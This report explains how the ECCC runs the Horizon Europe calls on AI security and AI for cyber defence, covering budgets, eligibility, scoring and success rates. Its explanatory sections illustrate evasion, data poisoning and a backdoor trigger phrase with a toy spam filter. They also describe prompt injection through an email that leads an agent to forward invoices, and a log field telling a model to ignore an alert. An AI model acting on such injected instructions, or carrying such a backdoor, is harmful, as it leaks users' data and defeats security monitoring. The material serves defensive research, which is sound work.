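# The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre's Horizon Europe calls on AI security

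## Who decides on, runs and pays for the calls

The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (ECCC) is a European Union body in Bucharest. It runs the cybersecurity part of Horizon Europe, the EU's research and innovation funding programme for 2021–2027, by inviting applications, signing grants and following the resulting projects. The European Commission chooses the subjects and supplies the money. Some of the money goes to security of AI, which means protecting AI models and systems against attack or manipulation. Some goes to AI for cyber defence, which means using AI to find, stop or recover from attacks on computer systems.

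### From programme to topic

Horizon Europe groups much of its research into thematic clusters, and cybersecurity belongs to Cluster 3, "Civil Security for Society". At an information day in Berlin in September 2025, the ECCC (2025) presented this cluster as the programme's response to threats against internal security, citizens and critical infrastructure, with cybersecurity research as one part.

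The Commission sets the subjects, budgets and conditions for Horizon Europe funding in decisions called work programmes, each covering one or two years. It adopted the 2025 work programme on 14 May 2025, and the next one covers 2026 and 2027. Each work programme contains calls, which are rounds of applications with an opening date and a deadline. Each call is divided into topics, and applicants write their proposal for a topic, which covers a single subject and has its own text and budget. The 2025 cybersecurity call, for example, ran from 12 June to 12 November and offered €90.55 million across six topics. The largest topic, at €40 million, was on generative AI for cybersecurity, while three topics on post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers) shared €16 million.

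The type of grant and the method of payment also vary by topic. A Research and Innovation Action (RIA) funds research and early development and normally covers up to 100% of eligible costs. An Innovation Action funds work closer to practical use, such as pilots with the organisations that would run the new tools. Under a budget-based grant, the EU reimburses the partners' actual costs. Under a lump sum grant, it pays a fixed amount when the partners complete agreed work packages, and they do not report their actual costs. In the 2025 call, the generative AI topic was a budget-based RIA, and the topic on privacy-enhancing technologies was a lump sum RIA.

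Every topic has a code. In HORIZON-CL3-2025-02-CS-ECCC-01, "CL3" stands for Cluster 3, "CS" for cybersecurity, "ECCC" for the body in charge of the call and "01" for the topic.

### The ECCC and its Governing Board

The European Parliament and the Council set up the European Cybersecurity Industrial, Technology and Research Competence Centre (ECCC) through Regulation (EU) 2021/887 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). Article 1 gives the ECCC "an essential role" in the cybersecurity part of the Digital Europe Programme, a separate EU programme that pays for deploying digital technology. For Horizon Europe, it says only that the ECCC "shall contribute". The ECCC can receive up to about €1.65 billion from Digital Europe, including up to €32 million for its own administration, but the Regulation sets no comparable fixed sum from Horizon Europe.

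The Regulation entered into force in June 2021, but the ECCC did not become financially independent of the Commission until 24 September 2024. The ECCC's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) is therefore the first to cover a full year of autonomy. According to the report, 33 of the ECCC's 37 posts for temporary and contract staff were filled at the end of 2025, and candidates turned down seven of the 15 jobs it offered that year. The ECCC attributes its difficulty in hiring contract staff partly to the low salary weighting that the EU applies to Romania.

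A Governing Board directs the ECCC. Each Member State has one representative on the Board and the Commission has two. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, attends as a permanent observer. The Board seeks consensus, but if members can't agree, a decision needs at least 75% of all votes. The Commission holds 26% of the votes on work programmes, the budget and most other decisions about EU funds, so it can block any of these decisions alone.

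The Executive Director, currently Luca Tagliaretti, runs the ECCC day to day and answers to the Board. The ECCC is also setting up a Strategic Advisory Group of up to 20 people from industry, research and civil society. It advertised for the first members at the end of 2025 and expected the group to start work in the second quarter of 2026.

The national coordination centres may be the most useful part of the structure for applicants. Every Member State has named one, as have two associated countries (non-EU countries that take part in EU programmes by agreement). Under Article 7 of the Regulation, the centres' tasks include giving technical help to people preparing applications for projects that the ECCC manages. They also circulate requests from organisations looking for partners. In early results from a survey of the cybersecurity community that drew 350 responses, 85% of respondents were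 not fully aware of what the national centres do.

### What the Commission keeps and what it hands over

The ECCC advises on the Horizon Europe work programme but does not draft it. Under Article 5 of the Regulation, it offers expert advice on industry, technology and research while the Commission prepares its drafts, and the ECCC records that in 2025 it "contributed, via EC, to the discussions". It does write the cybersecurity work programme for Digital Europe, whose first edition the Board adopted in March 2025 and amended twice that year. The Board also adopts a Strategic Agenda with priorities for European cybersecurity, which does not bind those who decide on annual work programmes. A researcher who believes that the AI topics neglect an important kind of attack therefore has to persuade the Commission, though the ECCC can pass the argument on.

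Under the Regulation, the Board would have a larger role in joint actions, because it would adopt their work programme itself. Member States may co-fund these actions, with Horizon Europe matching their contributions. No joint action took place in 2025, but a working group of the Board has been looking at possible ones.

The Commission entrusts the rest of Horizon Europe's cybersecurity part to the ECCC by contract. Article 5(5) of the Regulation, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, allows but does not require the Commission to do this for topics that Member States do not co-fund. The contract is a contribution agreement, under which the ECCC runs calls and grants on the Commission's behalf and the Commission transfers the funds. The agreement for the 2025 call added €90.55 million to the ECCC's budget, exactly the amount on offer to applicants. It is dated 1 September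 2025, more than eleven weeks after the call opened.

The ECCC then publishes the call and organises the evaluation, in which a panel of independent experts ranks the proposals. The ECCC's Executive Director approves the list of projects based on that ranking and signs the grant agreements. ECCC staff monitor the projects, agree changes to the grants and make payments.

The ECCC still relies on the Commission and its agencies for several tasks. Under a service agreement that took effect in January 2026, the European Research Executive Agency manages the experts who evaluate Horizon proposals. The Commission's research department provides the grant management software, and its Common Audit Service checks Horizon spending afterwards. Based on those audits, the error rate remaining after corrections is 4.05% for Horizon Europe as a whole, about twice the 2% ceiling, so the ECCC's annual report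 includes a formal reservation. The auditors examined none of the ECCC's own Horizon projects in 2025, so this figure does not measure the ECCC's performance.

### The older calls and the portfolio

The ECCC also lists the 2023 and 2024 Horizon Europe cybersecurity calls, HORIZON-CL3-2023-CS-01 and HORIZON-CL3-2024-CS-01, among those it manages. The letters "ECCC" first appear in the call codes in 2025.

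The 2024 call opened on 27 June 2024, three months before the ECCC gained its autonomy, and closed on 20 November, two months after. The ECCC lists the evaluation and the signing of the 12 resulting grants as part of its work for 2025. It took over the 2023 call at a later stage, as a set of projects to manage, but its annual report gives no date for the transfer.

At the end of 2025 the ECCC had 40 Horizon projects running or in preparation, including the 12 from the 2024 call. It publishes no breakdown of the rest. It signed seven amendments to Horizon grants in 2025 and reports that it made no Horizon payments that year. The first payments under the 2023 call are due in 2026.

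"No payments" most likely refers to the instalments that follow a project's periodic report, not to advances. The ECCC lists the statement under "Reporting and Payment", and its 2025 budget gained €55 million specifically for Horizon payments. Projects normally receive an advance when they start, and the 12 projects from the 2024 call were already running. Either way, by the end of 2025 the ECCC had not yet taken a Horizon project through the full cycle of report, review and payment. It had far more practice with Digital Europe, where it had 165 projects under way and processed 51 payments during the year.

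The ECCC assigns the same 19 posts to calls, grants and procurement under both programmes. That is nearly eleven existing projects per post, not counting work on new calls.

### Research money and deployment money

The ECCC advertises Horizon Europe and Digital Europe side by side, often at the same event, so newcomers can easily confuse them. Horizon Europe funds research and early prototypes, while Digital Europe funds putting tools into use and covers a smaller share of the costs. The first Digital Europe call of 2025 covered 50% of costs on all three topics, compared with up to 100% in a Horizon RIA. That Digital Europe call was also open only to organisations established in, and controlled from, eligible countries, which excluded many European subsidiaries of foreign companies.

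*Upcoming funding opportunities for cybersecurity* (Tirtea, 2026) sets out the ECCC's plans for both Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. Digital Europe has a separate budget line for AI, with €15 million in 2026 and another €15 million in 2027 for "cybersecure tools, technologies and services relying on AI". The Horizon Europe call is worth €56.2 million in 2026 and €71.8 million in 2027, but AI gets only part of this money because the calls also cover subjects such as cryptography and secure software.

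The 2026 instalment of the Digital Europe money is open to applicants until 14 January 2027. According to CADE's *EU cybersecurity centre opens €96 million funding call*, the €15 million is for tools that help public authorities, security teams and operators of essential services detect threats, find vulnerabilities, and respond to and recover from incidents. Another €20 million in the same call is for AI-powered security products suited to small and medium-sized companies.

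All of this is AI for cyber defence. The Horizon Europe call that the ECCC (2026) announced on 13 March 2026 includes a topic on the security, privacy and robustness of AI models, which suits a team that wants to study how attackers manipulate a model and how to prevent it. Digital Europe is a better fit for a company with a nearly finished detection product, provided that the company can raise the half of the costs that the grant does not cover.

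### After 2027

Both programmes end in 2027 with the EU's current long-term budget. On 16 July 2025 the Commission proposed a European Competitiveness Fund for the next budget period, 2028–2034. The Fund aims to merge 14 existing funding instruments into one, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026). The proposal would repeal the regulation behind Digital Europe and so end the programme, which provides most of the ECCC's work. Horizon Europe would continue alongside the Fund and grow, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission 2028-2034 budget proposal includes substantial increase for cyber*.

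National governments agreed on most of their position on the European Competitiveness Fund on 16 June 2026. The Council of the EU's *Regulation on establishing the European Competitiveness Fund* (2026) keeps the repeal of Digital Europe and leaves every amount open until the wider budget talks conclude. Science|Business reported in *Council agreement on Competitiveness Fund would give EU governments a central role* that governments also want more say over the Fund's priorities at each stage, including over its work programmes. If they succeed, the ECCC's current freedom to write its own Digital Europe work programme may not carry over to the Fund.

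The June agreement is the governments' mandate for negotiating with the European Parliament, according to ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on position on European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026). The final rules depend on the budget deal, which was still being negotiated on 28 July, the date of IDDRI's *The EU's multiannual financial framework for 2028-2034* (2026).

In October 2025 the ECCC's Board asked a working group to assess what role the ECCC should have under the next budget and the proposed Fund. It also asked the group to start on a new Strategic Agenda in 2026, since the current one expires in 2027. Under the provisional deal on the ECCC's founding Regulation, described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *New Cybersecurity Competence Centre and network*, the EU will wind up the ECCC after 31 December 2029 unless an evaluation leads to an extension.

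The ECCC plans to open the last Horizon cybersecurity call of the current programme in March 2027. In the 2025 round, it allowed 13 months between opening the call and signing grants. On the same timetable, projects from the 2027 call would begin in spring 2028, and any three-year projects would still be running more than a year after the ECCC's mandate ends.

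## What the AI topics ask for and how much they pay

The Commission has included four AI topics in the Horizon Europe cybersecurity calls since 2023. Two fund the security of AI: "Security of robust AI systems" (2023) and "Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems" (SecureAI, 2026). The other two fund AI for cyber defence: "Generative AI for Cybersecurity applications" (2025) and "Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity applications" (2027). The 2024 call had no AI topic. Only the 2027 topic has not opened yet.

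| Topic | Strand | Grant type and payment | Budget | Expected grant | Expected projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of robust AI systems (2023) | Security of AI | RIA, actual costs | €15m | €4–6m | 2 |
| Generative AI for Cybersecurity applications (2025) | AI for cyber defence | RIA, actual costs | €40m | €12–14m | 3 |
| SecureAI (2026) | Security of AI | Innovation Action, lump sum | €21.2m | €3–4m | 4–5 |
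| Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity applications (2027) | AI for cyber defence | RIA, lump sum | €24.8m | €4–5m | 5–6 |

The 2025 figures come from the European Commission's adopted *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2025* (2025), and the 2026 and 2027 figures come from its adopted *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025). The grant sizes are estimates, and applicants may request different amounts.

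The 2023 topic's budget was almost certainly €15 million. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2023-2024* (2022) set it at €12 million, and EuroAccess' *Security of robust AI systems* still lists that amount. A draft amendment from February 2023, also titled *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2023-2024* (2023), raised it to €15 million. Agence Europe reported that the Commission adopted an amendment on 31 March 2023, and European Digital Innovation Hubs' *Funding Programmes Cybersecurity* listed €15 million while the call was open. The draft kept the expected number of projects at two, although €15 million would cover three grants of €5 million.

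None of the four topics sets a starting or target technology readiness level (TRL), which is measured on a nine-step scale from a basic idea to a system in everyday use. The Commission did set levels for the 2025 topic on operational cybersecurity, where tools had to start at TRL 4 or higher (already working in a laboratory) and reach at least TRL 7 (a prototype demonstrated in real operating conditions). Applicants to the AI topics choose their own starting and target levels, guided only by the grant type. SecureAI is an Innovation Action, so a proposal that stops at a laboratory result would probably look weak.

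### Security of AI: the 2023 and 2026 topics

The 2023 text lists two expected outcomes, and projects could contribute to either or both. The first combines security by design, meaning that developers build in protection from the start, with resilience to adversarial attacks, which deliberately manipulate an AI system's inputs or training to make it fail. The second is "context awareness" in machine learning. For example, a car's vision system might mistake a stop sign with stickers on it for a speed limit sign, but it could flag that reading as doubtful if it also took into account that the car was approaching a junction.

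In the scope, the Commission mentions adversarial machine learning, data poisoning and AI "at the edge", meaning models that run on devices such as cameras. It also hopes for future certification schemes, but prescribes no methods, tests or sectors. The text doesn't mention language models, which is unsurprising because the Commission adopted it six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Projects such as cPAID and GuardAI originated from this brief.

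SecureAI is more detailed. Applicants must contribute to at least one of four outcomes:

- AI models and systems that resist different classes of manipulation
- new defences against new families of attack
- methods for detecting and mitigating attacks such as data poisoning, backdoors and misclassification
- AI systems that keep data confidential, so that governments and companies can run them in-house

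The scope then sets out three lines of work: hardening models against manipulated inputs, improving the detection of tampered training data, and developing what the Commission calls "Private AI", in which data and computation stay inside a protected environment. Projects should also include real-time anomaly detection and robust federated learning, and comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI.

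The move from an RIA to an Innovation Action lowers the funding rate for companies. Under the 2023 topic the rate was 100%. *Verbesserung der Sicherheit, Privatsphäre und Robustheit von KI-Modellen und -Systemen* (2025), from Germany's national coordination centre (NKCS), gives the SecureAI rate as 100% for non-profit bodies and 70% for profit-making ones. A company with €500,000 of costs would therefore have to find €150,000 itself.

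The grants are also smaller than in 2023. In *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems*, the Dutch government agency RVO expects projects to last three years. If ten partners shared €3.5 million equally over that time, each would receive about €117,000 a year, enough for one or two researchers.

### How the attacks work

A simplified email filter can illustrate all three attacks. Suppose an email provider's filter adds 2 points for every suspicious link in a message, subtracts 1 point for every ordinary business word, such as "invoice", and blocks any message that scores 4 or more. A fraudulent message with three suspicious links and no ordinary business words scores 6, so the filter blocks it. Real models have far more of these point values, called weights, and training sets them, but attackers exploit them in similar ways.

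In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a finished model. Here the fraudster adds three business words to the message, lowering its score from 6 to 3, and it gets through. The Commission does not use the word "evasion" in the SecureAI text, but writes of "adversarial perturbations" and "misclassification".

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. Suppose the provider retrains its filter every week on messages that users have marked as safe or unsafe. The fraudster opens hundreds of accounts and marks messages full of links as safe. After retraining, a link adds 1 point instead of 2, so the original message scores 3 and gets through unchanged.

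A backdoor is a hidden reaction to a trigger that only the attacker knows. The fraudster sends those same accounts a few dozen fraudulent messages containing the phrase "blue heron 47" and marks the messages as safe. The filter learns to subtract a large number of points for that phrase but keeps blocking other fraud. Ordinary tests won't reveal the backdoor because no tester thinks to try the phrase. An attacker can also publish a ready-made model with a backdoor and wait for others to download it.

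### How the defences work

Adversarial training means attacking your own model and then training it on the results. The provider adds business words to fraudulent messages, labels them as fraud and retrains the filter. Suppose each business word now subtracts only 0.2 points. The message with three links and three business words scores 5.4, so the filter blocks it, and the fraudster needs eleven business words instead of three to get through. Adversarial training usually makes attacks harder but not impossible, and it works best against the kinds of change the engineers thought of.

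Anomaly detection flags data that differs from the rest. If 400 near-identical messages arrive from accounts that are one day old, the provider can hold them back from training until a person checks them. SecureAI pairs this with provenance tracking, which records where each piece of training data came from. If the provider discovers the fraud later, it can remove everything those accounts contributed and retrain. A patient attacker can still get past anomaly detection by making the poisoned data look ordinary.

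Federated learning lets several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each one trains on its own data and sends only the resulting changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. A dishonest participant can damage the model by sending false changes. Suppose four banks propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 to a weight, and an attacker who controls a fifth proposes −20. The average is −3.2, which ruins the model. A robust method might take the middle value instead, which is 1.0. This works as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the participants.

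Privacy-enhancing technologies protect the data used to train or query a model. One, secure aggregation, hides each participant's contribution from the server. In a simple version, one bank adds 7 to its number and another subtracts 7 from its own. The server can't work out either original number, but the total is still correct. Another, homomorphic encryption, allows computation on encrypted data. A hospital could send an encrypted scan to a model and receive an encrypted diagnosis, and the model's operator couldn't read either.

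Some of these defences conflict. The server has to compare individual contributions to take the middle value, but secure aggregation hides them. The Commission lists both robust federated learning and secure aggregation in the SecureAI scope without mentioning the conflict. A consortium that offers both should explain how it would reconcile them.

### AI for cyber defence: the 2025 and 2027 topics

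The 2025 topic is the largest of the four, and applicants could choose between two outcomes. The first is generative AI that monitors systems, detects and responds to attacks, and helps systems repair themselves. The Commission's examples include writing detection rules, turning threat intelligence into reports and working out what malware does. The Commission also wants better protection against stolen passwords and unauthorised access, and tools that adapt to new attacks, because many existing tools rely on fixed rules.

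The second outcome mostly concerns compliance. It covers generative AI tools that help organisations apply the AI Act, the NIS2 Directive (the EU's cybersecurity rules for important organisations) and the Cyber Resilience Act (its security rules for digital products). The Commission reserved at least two grants for the first outcome and at least one for the second, provided enough proposals met the quality thresholds. With three grants expected, about a third of the €40 million would go to the second outcome. That grant, at €12–14 million, would exceed half the SecureAI budget.

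Proposals for the 2025 topic also had to define performance indicators with baselines, so that others can measure progress. The Commission encouraged applicants to use open-source technology where feasible and to include small companies. The Commission does not explain why these grants are three to four times as large as those in the other cyber defence topic or SecureAI, but the cost of training and testing generative models may be one reason.

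For 2027, the Commission returns to smaller grants and broadens the subject to all types of AI, including generative AI. A proposal must address at least one of three outcomes: real-time threat detection, AI that adapts as threats change, and much faster recovery after an attack. The scope covers the first two and adds support for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Because the scope has no separate line of work on recovery, an applicant who chooses that outcome has more freedom but must explain more in the proposal.

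The call is due to open on 2 March 2027 and close on 15 September 2027. The ECCC's Executive Director may move the opening by up to a month in either direction and delay the deadline by up to two months.

The 2027 topic also covers some security of AI. The Commission notes that attackers can manipulate AI-driven defences, and asks applicants to address that risk. The risk matters most for systems that keep learning after installation. An attacker could increase suspicious traffic a little each day until the system learns to treat it as normal, which is a slow form of data poisoning.

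### How the budget divides

From 2025 to 2027, the AI topics account for €86.0 million of the €218.55 million in the Horizon cybersecurity calls, or 39%.

| Year | Whole call | AI for cyber defence | Security of AI | AI share of call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | €90.55m | €40.0m | – | 44% |
| 2026 | €56.2m | – | €21.2m | 38% |
| 2027 | €71.8m | €24.8m | – | 35% |
| Total | €218.55m | €64.8m | €21.2m | 39% |

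In these three calls, AI for cyber defence receives about three times as much as security of AI, with 30% of the total budget against 10%. Adding the €15 million from 2023 brings security of AI to €36.2 million and reduces the ratio to less than two to one.

The 39% also leaves out AI work in other topics. The €20 million topic on software and hardware security in 2026 includes AI-driven security testing and tools that find and patch vulnerabilities automatically. In 2027, a €24 million topic on securing connected devices and cloud computing includes AI-driven anomaly detection. The cryptography topics also include some AI work. For example, the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre's *Increased Cybersecurity* (2025) lists AI-based methods for finding weaknesses in post-quantum cryptography among the outcomes of the 2025 call.

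The Commission gives no separate amounts for this work, so the table can't include it. Most of it uses AI to test or protect other technology, so counting it would probably widen the gap between the two strands, although the work on securing AI within the 2027 topic would offset this slightly.

### SecureAI and the threats to language models and agents

Prompt injection and the theft of model weights are two major threats to today's language models. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a model will read. Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The model receives the request and the instruction as parts of the same text and may follow both, forwarding the invoices if the agent has permission to send email.

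Weight theft means copying the numbers that a model learned in training. The thief can then run the model without paying to develop it, remove its safeguards, and search it for weaknesses without being observed.

The Commission names neither threat in the SecureAI text and does not mention language models, generative AI or agents. The wording could still cover prompt injection, because the scope includes attacks that "manipulate inputs" and one of the outcomes is defences against "new attack families". The topic also covers AI systems as well as models, so a project could study an agent's permissions and tools.

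A proposal solely about preventing the theft of model weights would have a weak claim to be within scope. The closest passage, on Private AI, calls for computation and data to stay within "trusted execution boundaries". Hardware that isolates a computation can protect a model's weights as well as the data, but the Commission's stated aim in that passage is to protect personal and other sensitive data.

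The methods in the text also suit older kinds of AI better. Adversarial training works best when engineers can define the limits of an attack, such as a change to a few pixels in an image. Attacks written in ordinary language have no such limits. Developers of agents therefore also restrict what an agent may do after it has read untrusted text, or require a person to approve risky actions, but the Commission mentions neither approach.

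The SecureAI text also leaves gaps on testing. It has no equivalent of the 2025 requirement for performance indicators with baselines, and it does not require projects to test their defences against attackers who know how those defences work. A defence that stops every known attack may fail as soon as an attacker adapts to it. Applicants can still commit to such tests, and evaluators would have good reason to reward those who do.

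There is still a reasonable case for broad wording, because it lets researchers respond to what attackers actually do. The Commission adopted the text in December 2025, and if the projects follow the 2025 round's timetable, they will start around April 2027 and run until about spring 2030. A fixed list of attacks could be out of date long before then. Older attacks also remain a threat, because many organisations still depend on AI that sorts images or network traffic. Poisoning and backdoors threaten language models too, since developers train them on web text that almost anyone can write.

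But the Commission could have kept the wording broad and still named prompt injection as an example, as it did with data poisoning. It could also have reserved a grant for work on language models. It reserved grants in this way in the 2025 generative AI topic and the 2026 topic on software and hardware security. SecureAI reserves no grants, so all four or five could go to projects on image recognition or data privacy.

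Teams that missed SecureAI can still propose work on prompt injection under the 2027 topic if they tie it to cyber defence. For example, a security operations centre might use a language model to read its logs, which contain text that attackers can write, such as the username in a failed login. An attacker could use that field to tell the model to ignore the next alert. Protecting the model against this would address one of the adversarial risks that the Commission asks applicants to cover.

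## How a consortium applies and is selected

The 2026 call closed on 15 September 2026, so the next chance to apply is the 2027 call. The ECCC ran the 2026 call in a single stage, so applicants submitted a full proposal at the outset instead of a short outline.

### Choosing the topic

Some secondary listings get the grant type, grant size or country rules wrong, so applicants should take these from the work programme. The consultancy Tikopro, for example, describes cryptographic research but lists it as an Innovation Action with grants of €3–4 million, which are the terms for SecureAI. In the European Commission's *Horizon Europe* work programme for 2026–2027, the cryptography topic is a Research and Innovation Action (RIA) with grants of €2–3 million. The Icelandic government's page *Applications open for Horizon Europe cybersecurity grants* (Island.is, 2026) lists all three topics as open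 only to organisations from the EU and the European Economic Area, which could wrongly put off a British or Swiss team.

The grant type matters most to companies, which had to cover 30% of their own costs under SecureAI but can recover all of them under the 2027 AI topic.

### Forming the consortium

Under Horizon Europe's general rules, a consortium must include at least three organisations that are independent of each other, each from a different EU Member State or associated country, with at least one from a Member State. A German university, a Spanish company and a Norwegian institute would qualify. A German university with two Spanish companies would not, because they come from only two countries, and a British, Swiss and Norwegian team would lack a partner from a Member State. Universities, research organisations and public bodies also need a gender equality plan.

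Winning consortia are usually much larger than the minimum. The 12 projects from the 2024 call have 179 participants, or about 15 each. If a SecureAI grant were split among that many participants, each would receive a small share.

### Who controls each partner

For all the AI topics from 2025 to 2027, every participant must be based in a Member State or an associated country, and no government or organisation from any other country may control it, directly or indirectly. Control means the power to exercise decisive influence, so a minority shareholder may have it, for instance through a right to veto the budget. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it can't take part because its owner, Alphabet, is American.

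Participants state who owns and controls them in an ownership control declaration, one of the forms listed in EU Funding Assistance's *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems (SecureAI)*. A start-up with foreign investors should work through the form before it joins a bid. If it is later found ineligible, the other partners lose its share of the work, and a small consortium may fall below the minimum of three partners.

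The European Commission justifies the restriction by the need to protect the EU's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy, and security". It doesn't explain the danger in detail, but a project may discover how to defeat AI systems that European governments use, and some projects may handle classified information. A foreign parent company could obtain those findings, or its own government could force it to hand them over. The autonomy case is that public money should build up European suppliers rather than subsidiaries whose owners can move the results abroad.

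Many of the leading developers of large AI models are American, and European researchers can't bring these companies' security teams into the project. The project therefore loses expertise about the models' training and weaknesses that outsiders can't easily get. The researchers can still test the models from outside and read what the companies publish.

The Commission has been more flexible on other subjects. According to the ECCC, the three post-quantum topics of 2025 were also open to organisations from OECD countries, including the United States. The 2025 topic on privacy-enhancing technologies had no such ownership rule, only a restriction to protect European communication networks. An OECD rule for SecureAI would have admitted American companies while still excluding Chinese ones, though it would have done less for European autonomy. It would probably still have been the better choice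 for research on attacks against large models.

### The United Kingdom, Switzerland and other associated countries

The United Kingdom became an associated country in 2024, so British organisations could receive EU money from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 calls but not from the 2023 call. Switzerland became associated in 2025. Swiss organisations held eight places in winning projects from the 2024 call but received no EU money. UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy* confirms that they became eligible for funding from the 2025 call onwards.

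South Korea has also been associated since 2025 with the part of Horizon Europe that includes Cluster 3. Japan and Egypt were still finalising their agreements when the Commission presented the 2026–2027 rules. The Commission advised consortia to include Japanese and Egyptian organisations as full partners, and to switch them to unfunded "associated partners" if their country's agreement was not in place when the grant was signed. That fallback looks risky on the AI topics, because the Commission restricts participation in them as well as funding.

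### Writing the proposal

The main part of the proposal can be up to 45 pages for a lump sum grant and 40 for one based on actual costs. Applicants who exceed the limit get an automatic warning. If they don't shorten the document, the system hides the extra pages from the evaluators after the deadline, according to the European Commission's *General annexes* (2026). Evaluators might therefore not see a staffing plan placed at the end of an overlong proposal.

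Applicants can also miss the deadline because of a time zone error. The ECCC (2026) announced that the 2026 call would close at 17:00 CET, which is 18:00 in Brussels in September, when the city is on summer time. The official deadline was 17:00 Brussels time, which the call page, the ECCC's *Cybersecurity* (2026), correctly gave as CEST. An applicant who submitted at the announced time would have been an hour late.

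Evaluators judge proposals on three criteria:

- **Excellence:** clear objectives, work that goes beyond the state of the art, and sound methods
- **Impact:** a credible route to the outcomes in the topic text, and good plans for sharing and using the results
- **Quality and efficiency of the implementation:** a workable plan, a realistic view of the risks, and partners with the right skills and resources

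UKRO reports that the Commission removed "likely scale and significance" from the Impact criterion for 2026–2027. Applicants now have less reason to write long forecasts of economic benefits.

The criteria also show where bids tend to lose marks. A team may promise "robust AI" without naming the attacks it will study or the best existing defences, so evaluators can't tell whether the work is new. It may list a hospital as a future user but give it no part in the tests. Or it may assign six months of one researcher's time to a task that needs two years. For the 2025 generative AI topic, the Commission explicitly asked for performance indicators and baselines, so omitting them would also have been a weakness.

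### How the experts score and rank proposals

At least three independent experts read each proposal separately and then agree on a score from 0 to 5 for each criterion. A proposal normally needs at least 3 on every criterion and at least 10 out of 15 overall, so one with scores of 5, 5 and 2.5 fails despite its total of 12.5. A proposal that scores exactly 10 can pass, but it has almost no chance of a grant with this much competition.

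For Innovation Actions such as SecureAI, the Impact score is multiplied by 1.5 in the ranking. A proposal that scores 5 for Excellence, 4 for Impact and 4 for Implementation has a weighted total of 15. One that scores 4, 5 and 4 has 15.5 and ranks higher, although both have an unweighted total of 13. This favours teams with committed users over teams with slightly better science. The weighting doesn't apply to the 2027 AI topic, because it is a Research and Innovation Action (RIA).

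Budget and subject area, as well as ranking, determined which proposals won on the 2025 generative AI topic. If each consortium asked for €13 million, the €40 million available could fund only three. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe* work programme for 2025 also reserved separate grants for detection and for compliance tools, so detection teams would be competing for two of the three grants and compliance teams for one. If the three best detection proposals scored 14.5, 14 and 13.5, and the best compliance proposal scored 12, the compliance proposal would be funded ahead of the detection proposal that scored 13.5.

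### From result to signed grant

The ECCC planned to evaluate the 2025 proposals in January and February 2026, inform applicants in April, five months after the deadline, and sign the grants in July, eight months after the deadline. At the same pace, applicants to the 2026 call would get their results in February 2027 and sign in May. In *Opportunities in the call-2026 of Cluster-3 “Civil Security” Horizon Europe*, Martínez and Ripa (2026) expected projects across Cluster 3 to start between May and September 2027.

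After receiving the evaluation result and before signing the grant agreement, the partners complete the legal and financial paperwork and finalize the description of the work. They can't use this stage to repair a weak proposal, because the experts score the proposal as submitted.

Applicants for a lump sum grant estimate their costs in a detailed budget table, and the funding rates then determine the fixed amount. If the non-profit partners in a SecureAI bid expect to spend €2 million and the companies €2.5 million, the grant covers all of the non-profits' costs and 70% of the companies', for a total of €3.75 million. The partners divide that amount among their work packages.

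The ECCC pays for a work package in full if the partners carry out the work as described, even if the results are poor. This suits research on AI security, where a failed defence can be a useful result. For example, if a €600,000 work package is to build and test a detector for poisoned training data, the partners receive the full amount even if the detector performs badly, but the ECCC can withhold some of it if they skip the tests.

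In lump-sum grants, technical reviews examine in depth whether the partners completed each work package, according to the ECCC. One slow partner can delay payment for the others in the same package, so it makes sense to keep packages fairly small and describe the finished work precisely. For the 2025 generative AI grants, auditors may check the partners' actual costs instead.

### How strong the competition is

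The success rate has fallen by more than half since 2021.

| Call | Proposals | Selected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 105 | 15 | 14.3% |
| 2022 | 119 | 14 | 11.8% |
| 2023 | 158 | 12 | 7.6% |
| 2024 | 152 | 12 | 7.9% |
| 2025 | 265 | 15 | 5.7% |

The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from the Finnish funding agency Business Finland and count only eligible proposals. Those for 2024 and 2025 come from the ECCC and count every proposal it received. The difference is small, since Business Finland counted 150 eligible proposals for 2024 and the ECCC received 152. This suggests that almost all unsuccessful proposals that year were rejected because of their scores, not because they were ineligible.

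Between 2024 and 2025, the budget grew by half, but the number of proposals grew by 74%. For every project selected in 2025, almost 17 proposals were not selected. The ECCC's annual report doesn't break down the 265 proposals by topic. If they had been spread evenly, each topic would have drawn about 44, and a generative AI proposal would have had roughly a 7% chance of selection.

Cybersecurity is not unusually competitive within Cluster 3. In 2024 the success rate was 5% for infrastructure protection, 7% for disaster resilience and 9% for fighting crime and terrorism, but 15% for border management.

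A consortium's chance of selection can depend heavily on its topic. In the 2024 call, 15% of the places in proposals on post-quantum cryptography were in winning projects, compared with 6% for security in software and hardware development. Fewer teams have the skills for post-quantum cryptography, which may explain the gap. AI is a broader field, so AI proposals may not do as well.

### Who wins

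The ECCC's annual report gives details of participants for only one Horizon call, the 2024 call. It had no AI topic, so its participants are only a rough guide to who wins AI grants.

| Type of organisation | Places in all proposals | Places in winning projects | Share that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1,145 | 98 | 9% |
| Universities and schools | 484 | 35 | 7% |
| Research organisations | 313 | 35 | 11% |
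| Public bodies | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Others | 70 | 5 | 7% |

Companies held more than half of the places in the winning consortia. Small and medium-sized firms held 59 places, a third of the total, but requested about a quarter of the money. Public bodies had the highest success rate, perhaps because evaluators value partners who would use the results, but six places are too few to be sure.

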